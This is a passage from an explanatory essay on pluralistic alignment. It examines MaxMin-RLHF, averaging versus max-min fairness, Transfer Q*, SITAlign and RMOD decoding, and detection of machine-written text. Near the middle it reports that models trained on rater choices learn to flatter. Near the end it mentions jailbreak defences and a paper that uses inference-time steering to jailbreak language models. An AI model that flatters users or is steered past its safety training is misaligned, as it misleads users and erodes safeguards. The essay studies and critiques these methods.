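The even split in the example came from centring the rewards on zero, which the choices don't require. In the conference version of *SharedRep-RLHF* (2026), Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that choices determine each group's reward only up to a constant, but argue that their linear reward model, which has no free constant to add, makes the comparison between groups well defined.

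That is true mathematically, but who counts as worst off then depends on how the features are coded. Suppose a single feature is +1 for A and −1 for B, and the majority's weight on it is 1.10 and the minority's is −1.10. Recoding the feature as 2 for A and 0 for B keeps the difference the same, so the same weights predict the same choices. But the majority's rewards are now 2.20 for A and 0 for B, and the minority's are −2.20 and 0. The minority therefore counts as worst off under any policy that ever writes A, and the trained policy writes A only 10% of the time. A developer who takes the features from a language model's last layer has no reason to think that their zero point means the same level of satisfaction for every group.

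The same difficulty undermines the paper's lemma that the worst-off group is always the one whose own best policy is most spread out. Adding a constant to a group's rewards leaves its best policy unchanged but can change which group is worst off. Mukherjee and colleagues use this lemma to estimate how much data max-min training needs.

Developers could avoid this problem by comparing the groups' alignment gaps instead of their rewards, since a constant added to a group's rewards cancels out of its gap. In the example, a policy that minimizes the largest gap writes A and B equally often, whatever constants are added to the rewards. It also partly accounts for how strongly people feel. If the minority preferred B only 55% of the time, the policy would write A 71% of the time. The developer would have to estimate how well each group could do with a policy of its own, which takes extra computation.

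Even this relies on the size of the reward gaps, which under the Bradley-Terry model reflect how consistently people choose. A group that cares a great deal but answers carelessly would have small gaps. Halpern and colleagues describe a common convention in social choice of assuming that everyone's rewards lie between 0 and 1. This limits how much any one person can count, but the range is assumed rather than inferred from people's choices.

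### Averaging or protecting the worst-off

Averaging the groups' rewards avoids part of this problem, because adding a constant to one group's rewards raises the average for A and B equally and cannot change which is higher. Averaging also accounts for the size of each group. Under the max-min objective, 99% of people may have to give up half of what they want for the sake of 1% who barely mind, which is hard to defend for something like the tone of an answer.

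The argument for protecting the worst-off is that an average can hide poor results for some people. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but an egalitarian has a reason to prefer the first. That reason is stronger when the people who lose are already badly served and too few to change the result by giving more feedback. Single-reward RLHF approximates neither maximizing the average nor protecting the worst-off well, because it averages people's choices rather than their rewards.

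Developers cannot tell from ordinary preference comparisons whether raters favour averaging or max-min. Flanigan and Si (2026) prove in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that some priorities about a whole decision rule, such as egalitarianism or proportionality, can be impossible to detect from comparisons of individual outputs. Whether it is fair to give this user answer A depends on what other users get, and a rater who sees only A and B cannot express that. A person may also hold several priorities that conflict. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people about their priorities directly. Their model concerns one person at a time, and they developed it mainly for simpler decisions, such as who should receive a kidney, but the same limitation applies here.

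### One compromise or several answers

Both rules are meant to find one compromise policy. Much of the work on pluralistic alignment has a different aim and uses the three categories that Sorensen and colleagues proposed in 2024. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

- Overton pluralism means covering the range of views that people hold. The model would explain the case for expanding them, for expanding them with exemptions, and for leaving things as they are.
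- Steerable pluralism means following a stated perspective. Told to put access for people with limited mobility first, the model would answer on that basis.
- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as the population does. If 50% of people want expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model's answers would have the same proportions.

In the 80/20 example, an Overton response would include both A and B, a steerable model would give each user the one they ask for, and a distributional model would write A 74% of the time. Single-reward RLHF happens to produce that 74% at β = 1, but not at other values. The even split from MaxMin-RLHF is not pluralistic in any of these three senses.

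Overton pluralism lets readers weigh the views for themselves, and the developer doesn't need to know who is asking. It suits political questions better than matters of style, since an answer can't usefully be both friendly and unfriendly. In a survey that runs to October 2026, Wu and Bodhwani found that only four of the 29 studies that met their strictest criteria examined it.

Distributional pluralism is easy to check against surveys and makes sense for a model that simulates public opinion, but it leaves the answer an individual user gets to chance. It can also hide errors. If 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group choose an answer, a model that reverses the two figures still matches the overall 50%. MaxMin-RLHF at least tracks each group separately.

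Steerable and personalised models go furthest towards removing the loss. In the example, a separate policy for each group would give its members their preferred answer 90% of the time at β = 1, with no alignment gap for anyone. MaxMin-RLHF already does part of this, because its EM step learns a reward model for each group and can assign new users to one. Chakraborty and colleagues then train one policy because they want a single model that honours everyone's preferences. That seems unnecessary for the preferences they tested, since a user who wants a simple, concise or friendly answer can ask for one.

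A single policy makes more sense when people must share the result, such as a public notice or moderation rule, or when the system cannot know who is asking. Wu and Bodhwani add that predicting one user's preferences well does not show that a model represents the disagreements in a population. A model steered by a group label may also reflect stereotypes of the group instead of its members' views.

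### Preferences that should not count

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, reject the assumption behind all these approaches that every group's preferences deserve some weight. They want developers to train for competence while holding models to fixed standards of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to allow pluralism only where those standards are met. Their best evidence is that raters often reward agreement over correction, even though people say they want AI to be accurate. A model trained on those choices learns to flatter. They also argue that in places where bribery is normal, a model that followed local preferences would help people pay bribes.

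This is a serious problem for MaxMin-RLHF because its objective favors whichever group has the lowest reward, whatever that group wants. If 1% of raters consistently rewarded a false claim about vaccines, averaging would give them little influence, but in a two-answer case like the one above, max-min training could lead the model to repeat the claim half the time. The developer would have to exclude such preferences before identifying the worst-off group. SITAlign, a later method that Bedi co-authored, also uses minimum thresholds, but applies them to reward scores.

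Somebody still has to decide where the floor lies, and Kazeev and Phan admit that even lawfulness and honesty can conflict, as when European law requires omitting a search result. They also allow a wide range of legitimate trade-offs above the floor. Facts and laws do not determine whether an explanation should suit a child or a PhD student, so a developer who accepts their argument still needs a way to handle most of the disagreements MaxMin-RLHF was designed for.

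## What can be changed after training, when a model is in use?

A separate policy for each group would remove the alignment gap, but training and storing that many models takes a lot of compute and storage space. Decoding-time alignment gets a similar effect with one model. The developer leaves the model's parameters unchanged and adjusts its output probabilities as it generates text, so the system can apply a different reward for each user. This method also suits developers who can see a model's output probabilities but cannot retrain it.

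### How Transfer Q* scores the next token

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, but a reward model scores finished responses. To steer a model in mid-sentence, the system has to estimate how good the finished response will be if a given token comes next. In reinforcement learning this is the token's value, Q(s, z), where s is the prompt plus the text so far and z is the candidate token. Let Q* be the value when the best possible policy writes the rest. The ideal rule is then

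π(z | s) ∝ π_ref(z | s) · exp(Q*(s, z)/α).

This has the same form as the exact solution for RLHF, with the token's value in place of the reward and α in place of β. But computing Q* requires the best policy, which nobody has.

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, trained a scorer to judge unfinished text and used it to steer a frozen reference model. Its scores assume that the reference model will finish the response. Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, including Bedi (2024), object in *Transfer Q⋆* that these scores can be far from Q⋆, the value if an aligned policy finished the response, because the reference model writes worse endings than that policy would.

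Suppose one token begins a full explanation and another begins a one-line reply. The reply earns a reward of 2 whichever model finishes it. The explanation earns 4 if an aligned model finishes it, but only 1 if the reference model does. With α = 1 and equal starting probabilities, a system that relies on the reference model's endings begins the explanation 27% of the time, compared with 88% for one that relies on the aligned model's endings.

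Transfer Q* gets its endings from a model that somebody has already aligned, called the baseline model. In the direct version, the baseline model was trained for the same reward r that the developer now wants to maximise, usually with DPO. It completes the response after each candidate token, and r scores the result. The expected score is the estimate TQ(s, z), and the decoding rule becomes

π(z | s) ∝ π_BL(z | s) · exp(TQ(s, z)/α),

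where π_BL is the baseline model.

Averaging exp(r/β), instead of r, over the reference model's endings gives exactly the right next-token probabilities under the KL penalty. But estimating that average can take a great many samples, because it is dominated by a few very high-reward endings that the reference model rarely produces and an aligned model produces more often.

The direct version also needs a model already trained for the target reward, so it can align that model further but does not replace training. If each answer in the earlier pair, with its reward gap of 1.39, is treated as a single token, decoding with α = 1 raises A's share from the baseline model's 80% to 94%. Training with β = 0.5 would have produced the same share.

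The indirect version is for a baseline model trained on a reward, r_BL, that differs from the target reward, r. Chakraborty and colleagues correct for the difference by weighting each ending in proportion to exp((r − r_BL)/β). With β = 1, and ignoring a normalising factor, an ending that scores 2 on the target reward and 1 on the baseline reward has a weight of 2.7. If the scores are swapped, the weight is 0.37.

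This correction is valid on average, but the algorithm uses only one ending per candidate and multiplies its reward by its weight, which can produce the wrong ranking when rewards are negative. If we subtract 3 from all four scores above, the weights stay the same, but the better ending now counts as −2.7 and the worse one as −0.7, so the system chooses the worse one. Max-min training also depends on where a reward's zero point lies.

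### What the theorem bounds

The theorem in *Transfer Q⋆* covers only the direct version. It compares the decoding rule with the highest expected reward that any policy could earn:

shortfall ≤ β · KL(ρ* ‖ ρ_ref) − α · h.

Here ρ* is the best policy and ρ_ref is the reference model, both defined over whole responses. h is the sum, over all tokens, of how far the decoding rule departs from the baseline model, and it is never negative.

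The first term is often too large to be informative. If a single response scores highest, the best policy always writes that response, and its divergence from the reference model is minus the logarithm of the response's probability under that model. For a response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, the divergence is 69. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the first term alone exceeds any possible shortfall unless β is below about 0.014.

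Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the decoding rule earns at least α · h more expected reward than the baseline model alone. Steering therefore never lowers the expected reward, provided the values are exact. The bound is tightest when α · h is large, although they suggest choosing α to make this product as small as possible. They also show that the total divergence from the reference model is at most (1/β + T/α) times the maximum reward, where T is the number of tokens, so this limit grows with the length of the answer.

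The proof assumes exact averages over all possible endings, but the published algorithm estimates each token's value from one ending and picks the token with the highest score. It can therefore pick a token whose single ending happened to turn out well.

### Tests and cost

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the direct version in six set-ups, using models of about 7 billion parameters and three preference datasets. The system considered 10 candidate tokens at each step. Transfer Q* had the highest average reward in all six set-ups, but this is weak evidence of quality because the same reward model chose the tokens and scored the results. In three of the set-ups, GPT-4 also scored answers to 300 prompts on a scale of 1 to 10. The table shows how often Transfer Q* won or tied.

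| Compared with | UltraFeedback | HH-RLHF | Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS on the reference model | 86.7% | 72.0% | 75.3% |
| DPO | 70.7% | 77.3% | 70.0% |
| ARGS on the DPO model | 68.0% | 71.3% | 74.0% |
| Controlled decoding (approximate) | 66.7% | 65.3% | 67.3% |

ARGS is an earlier method that adjusts each token's probability using a reward model's feedback. Transfer Q*'s results against ARGS and DPO are fairly good, but counting ties as successes makes them look better. If two methods were equally good and tied 30% of the time, each would have a win-or-tie rate of 65%. Transfer Q*'s rates against controlled decoding, its closest rival, are at most about 65%. Chakraborty and colleagues also had no code for controlled decoding, so they tested an approximate version without its trained scorer.

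To test the indirect version, they made four artificial tasks by altering reward models and added two tasks with a different real reward model as the target. Transfer Q* again had the highest average reward on all six. The direct version did poorly on the artificial tasks, which suggests that the correction for mismatched rewards helps.

Some of the sample answers show errors that steering cannot fix, because a reward model can only choose among the likely endings, and these may all be wrong. When asked for the next number after 2, 6, 14, 30 and 62, the steered model claimed that each term is three times the last. Each is actually double the last plus 2, so the answer is 126. When asked to output only 1 or 0 to say whether an incident broke the rules, the model wrote a paragraph.

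The method also takes a lot of computation. For a 100-token answer, the baseline model generates 99 more tokens after each of the 10 candidates for the first token, 98 after each of the 10 candidates for the second, and so on. That adds up to 49,500 extra tokens and 1,000 calls to the reward model. The number of extra tokens grows with the square of the answer's length, so an answer of 2,048 tokens, the limit in these tests, would need about 21 million.

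Chakraborty and colleagues describe decoding as "rapid, efficient, and cost-effective" in their introduction but acknowledge the extra time in an appendix. They limited that time by using only 10 candidates and one ending for each. They also suggest training a small scorer to predict the values, as Mudgal and colleagues did, but they did not build one. Methods that skip the full endings still take extra time because, as *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* explains, calling a reward model on several candidates at every step adds considerable delay.

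A simpler method, called best-of-N, could use the same 49,500 tokens to generate 495 complete answers and have a reward model pick the best. Chakraborty and colleagues themselves treat best-of-N as the ideal and present Transfer Q* as narrowing the gap to it. Without a comparison using equal computing time, it is hard to see a practical case for Transfer Q* in the form they tested.

### Thresholds instead of weights

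Users usually want more than one thing from an answer. A common approach is to add up several rewards with fixed weights, but it is hard to say how much helpfulness a unit of harmlessness is worth. Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues (2025), in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, again with Bedi as a co-author, propose to maximise one reward while keeping the others above thresholds. They take the idea from Herbert Simon's work on satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough. Their method, SITAlign, uses the values from Transfer Q*. With two rewards, its rule is

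π(z | s) ∝ π_BL(z | s) · exp([Q₁(s, z) + λ · Q₂(s, z)]/α),

where Q₁ is the value for the main reward and Q₂ the value for the other. The multiplier λ is zero if the second reward already meets its threshold, and otherwise rises until it does. For any given λ this is the same as a weighted sum, but SITAlign recalculates λ at every token. A harmless question about cooking can therefore get an answer chosen purely for helpfulness, while a dangerous request puts more weight on harmlessness. Finding the exact λ would take too long during generation, so SITAlign uses a quadratic approximation, and the answer may miss its threshold.

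To show that a threshold makes sense, Chehade and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model generate 20 responses to each prompt they took from a safety dataset. A reward model scored the responses for harmlessness from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged more than 90% of those scoring above −12 to be harmless. Pushing the score much higher may therefore be unnecessary, though a threshold of −12 could still let through a harmful answer nearly one time in ten.

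The threshold also applies to the average harmlessness score, so individual answers can fall below it. Suppose one token leads to answers that score 2 for helpfulness and −20 for harmlessness, and another leads to answers that score 1 and −4. With α = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the system would choose the riskier token 73% of the time if only helpfulness counted. A threshold of −12 raises λ to 0.0625, and the system then chooses each token half the time. The average harmlessness is now −12, but half the answers still score −20. That may be acceptable for humour or length, but for safety a developer would want every answer to meet the threshold.

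In the main experiment, SITAlign maximised helpfulness with a threshold on harmlessness. GPT-4 compared the answers with those of the baseline model. SITAlign's win-or-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than that of multi-objective decoding (MOD), which uses a weighted combination. In a similar test with a threshold on humour, the gain was about 10%.

MOD scored higher on harmlessness, however, so part of SITAlign's gain came from accepting less harmlessness. A fairer test would shift MOD's weights towards helpfulness until the two methods were equally harmless. Chehade and colleagues also set a low threshold, at which the steered answers won or tied on harmlessness in 50% of comparisons with the baseline model and lost the rest. When they raised it, harmlessness improved slightly and then levelled off, while helpfulness fell.

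Chehade and colleagues write that choosing a threshold is "not particularly challenging" and suggest using GPT-4's judgments, refined with human feedback where available. That works if people agree on what is acceptable. If 80% of users would accept a score of −12 and 20% would insist on −6, a threshold based on pooled judgments has the same fault as a pooled reward. Users could set their own thresholds for humour or brevity, which is an advantage of applying thresholds during generation. They can't all set their own for harmlessness, because someone who wants dangerous help would choose a low one, and other people might be harmed. The company that runs the model would have to set that threshold. Chehade and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the constraints could use them to reinforce biases or an ideology.

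### Worst-case decoding

A system can also apply the max-min objective while it generates text. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called RMOD. It treats decoding as a game in which one player chooses the policy and an opponent puts the weight on the worst-performing objectives.

To save time, RMOD works in blocks of 16 tokens. For each block, the model writes 16 candidates, and trained scorers estimate how well each would serve each objective. The algorithm then finds the worst-case weights for the objectives and keeps the candidate with the highest weighted score. A 100-token answer therefore requires generating about 1,600 tokens instead of 49,500. On one graphics processor, RMOD took 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, compared with 3.14 for ordinary controlled decoding and 0.32 for the unsteered model.

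Son and colleagues tested RMOD on a 2-billion-parameter model with two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness. They measured how often GPT-4o rated the steered answer above the original model's answer, comparing each answer on its weaker objective. The rate was 59.1% for RMOD and 57.6% for the same decoder with equal weights. Even if GPT-4o judged all 1,024 test prompts, a difference of 1.5 points could easily be due to chance. RMOD led by more when reward models scored the answers, and it stayed ahead of equal weights with up to ten objectives, although both methods got worse as the number of objectives grew.

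RMOD compares scores for objectives rather than groups of people, but a developer could replace its reward models with the group reward models from MaxMin-RLHF. It would still be difficult to decide who is worst off, since RMOD compares raw scores from different reward models. The lowest score was for harmlessness in the two-objective test and for safety in a five-objective test. Either the model was worst at these, or their reward models give lower scores.

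Son and colleagues also trained the model on RMOD's own answers, after which it scored 57.9% and ran at normal speed. So this kind of training seems better when everyone has the same objective. Steering during generation makes more sense if the objective varies between users.

### Safety and the detection of machine-written text

The same techniques can defend a model against jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get round its safety training. *Immune*, which Bedi lists as a CVPR 2025 paper, applies inference-time alignment to models that take both images and text. This defence protects only the systems that run it, because it doesn't change the model's parameters. Whoever chooses the reward also decides what the model is steered towards, and *LIAR*, which Bedi lists as an EACL 2026 paper, uses inference-time alignment to jailbreak language models. Bedi also co-authored a 2024 paper on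 the safety of language models in robots, where a bad output can become a harmful physical action.

Researchers also study whether anyone can tell that a machine wrote a text. Some argue that detection is impossible because, as models get better at imitating people, even the best detector does little better than guessing. Bedi and co-authors replied that detection becomes possible with enough text unless human and machine writing have exactly the same distribution. Suppose some feature appears in 55% of a model's sentences and 45% of a person's. A detector that sees one sentence identifies the writer correctly 55% of the time, but with 100 independent sentences it is right about 84% of the time, and with 400 about 98%. Which argument applies depends on the size of the difference and the amount of text available. If the gap shrinks to 51% against 49%, reaching 98% accuracy takes about 10,000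 sentences, so a student essay is too short for detection. Real sentences are also not independent, and an author can edit the text to hide the difference. Even a detector with 98% accuracy would wrongly accuse about 20 of every 1,000 honest writers.

### Bedi on whether people can rely on AI

In September 2024, Bedi gave a public lecture at UCF called "Artificial Intelligence for Everything: Are We There Yet?" Sutter (2024), a student journalist, reported that Bedi's answer was no. Bedi said AI might one day handle a doctor's visit without a human doctor, but systems were not yet safe, robust or reliable enough. Bedi named diversity as one of the hardest problems in alignment and linked it to the impossibility result from MaxMin-RLHF. As an example, Bedi described an AI system that was asked about good family dynamics and answered with women managing the household and men providing for it.

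Bedi has since turned to systems that correct themselves. UCF reports that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, has given Bedi's team $340,000 for a one-year project on "self-hardening". The aim is an AI system that notices attempts to manipulate it with misleading or hostile inputs and responds by strengthening its own reasoning. Bedi calls this a move "beyond surface-level alignment" and does not want systems to rely only on fixed safety rules or outside corrections. By that standard, the decoding methods above are fairly superficial, since they correct a model from outside and leave it unchanged. Self-hardening would have to change how the model itself responds, and it would still need a way to tell an improvement from a new mistake.
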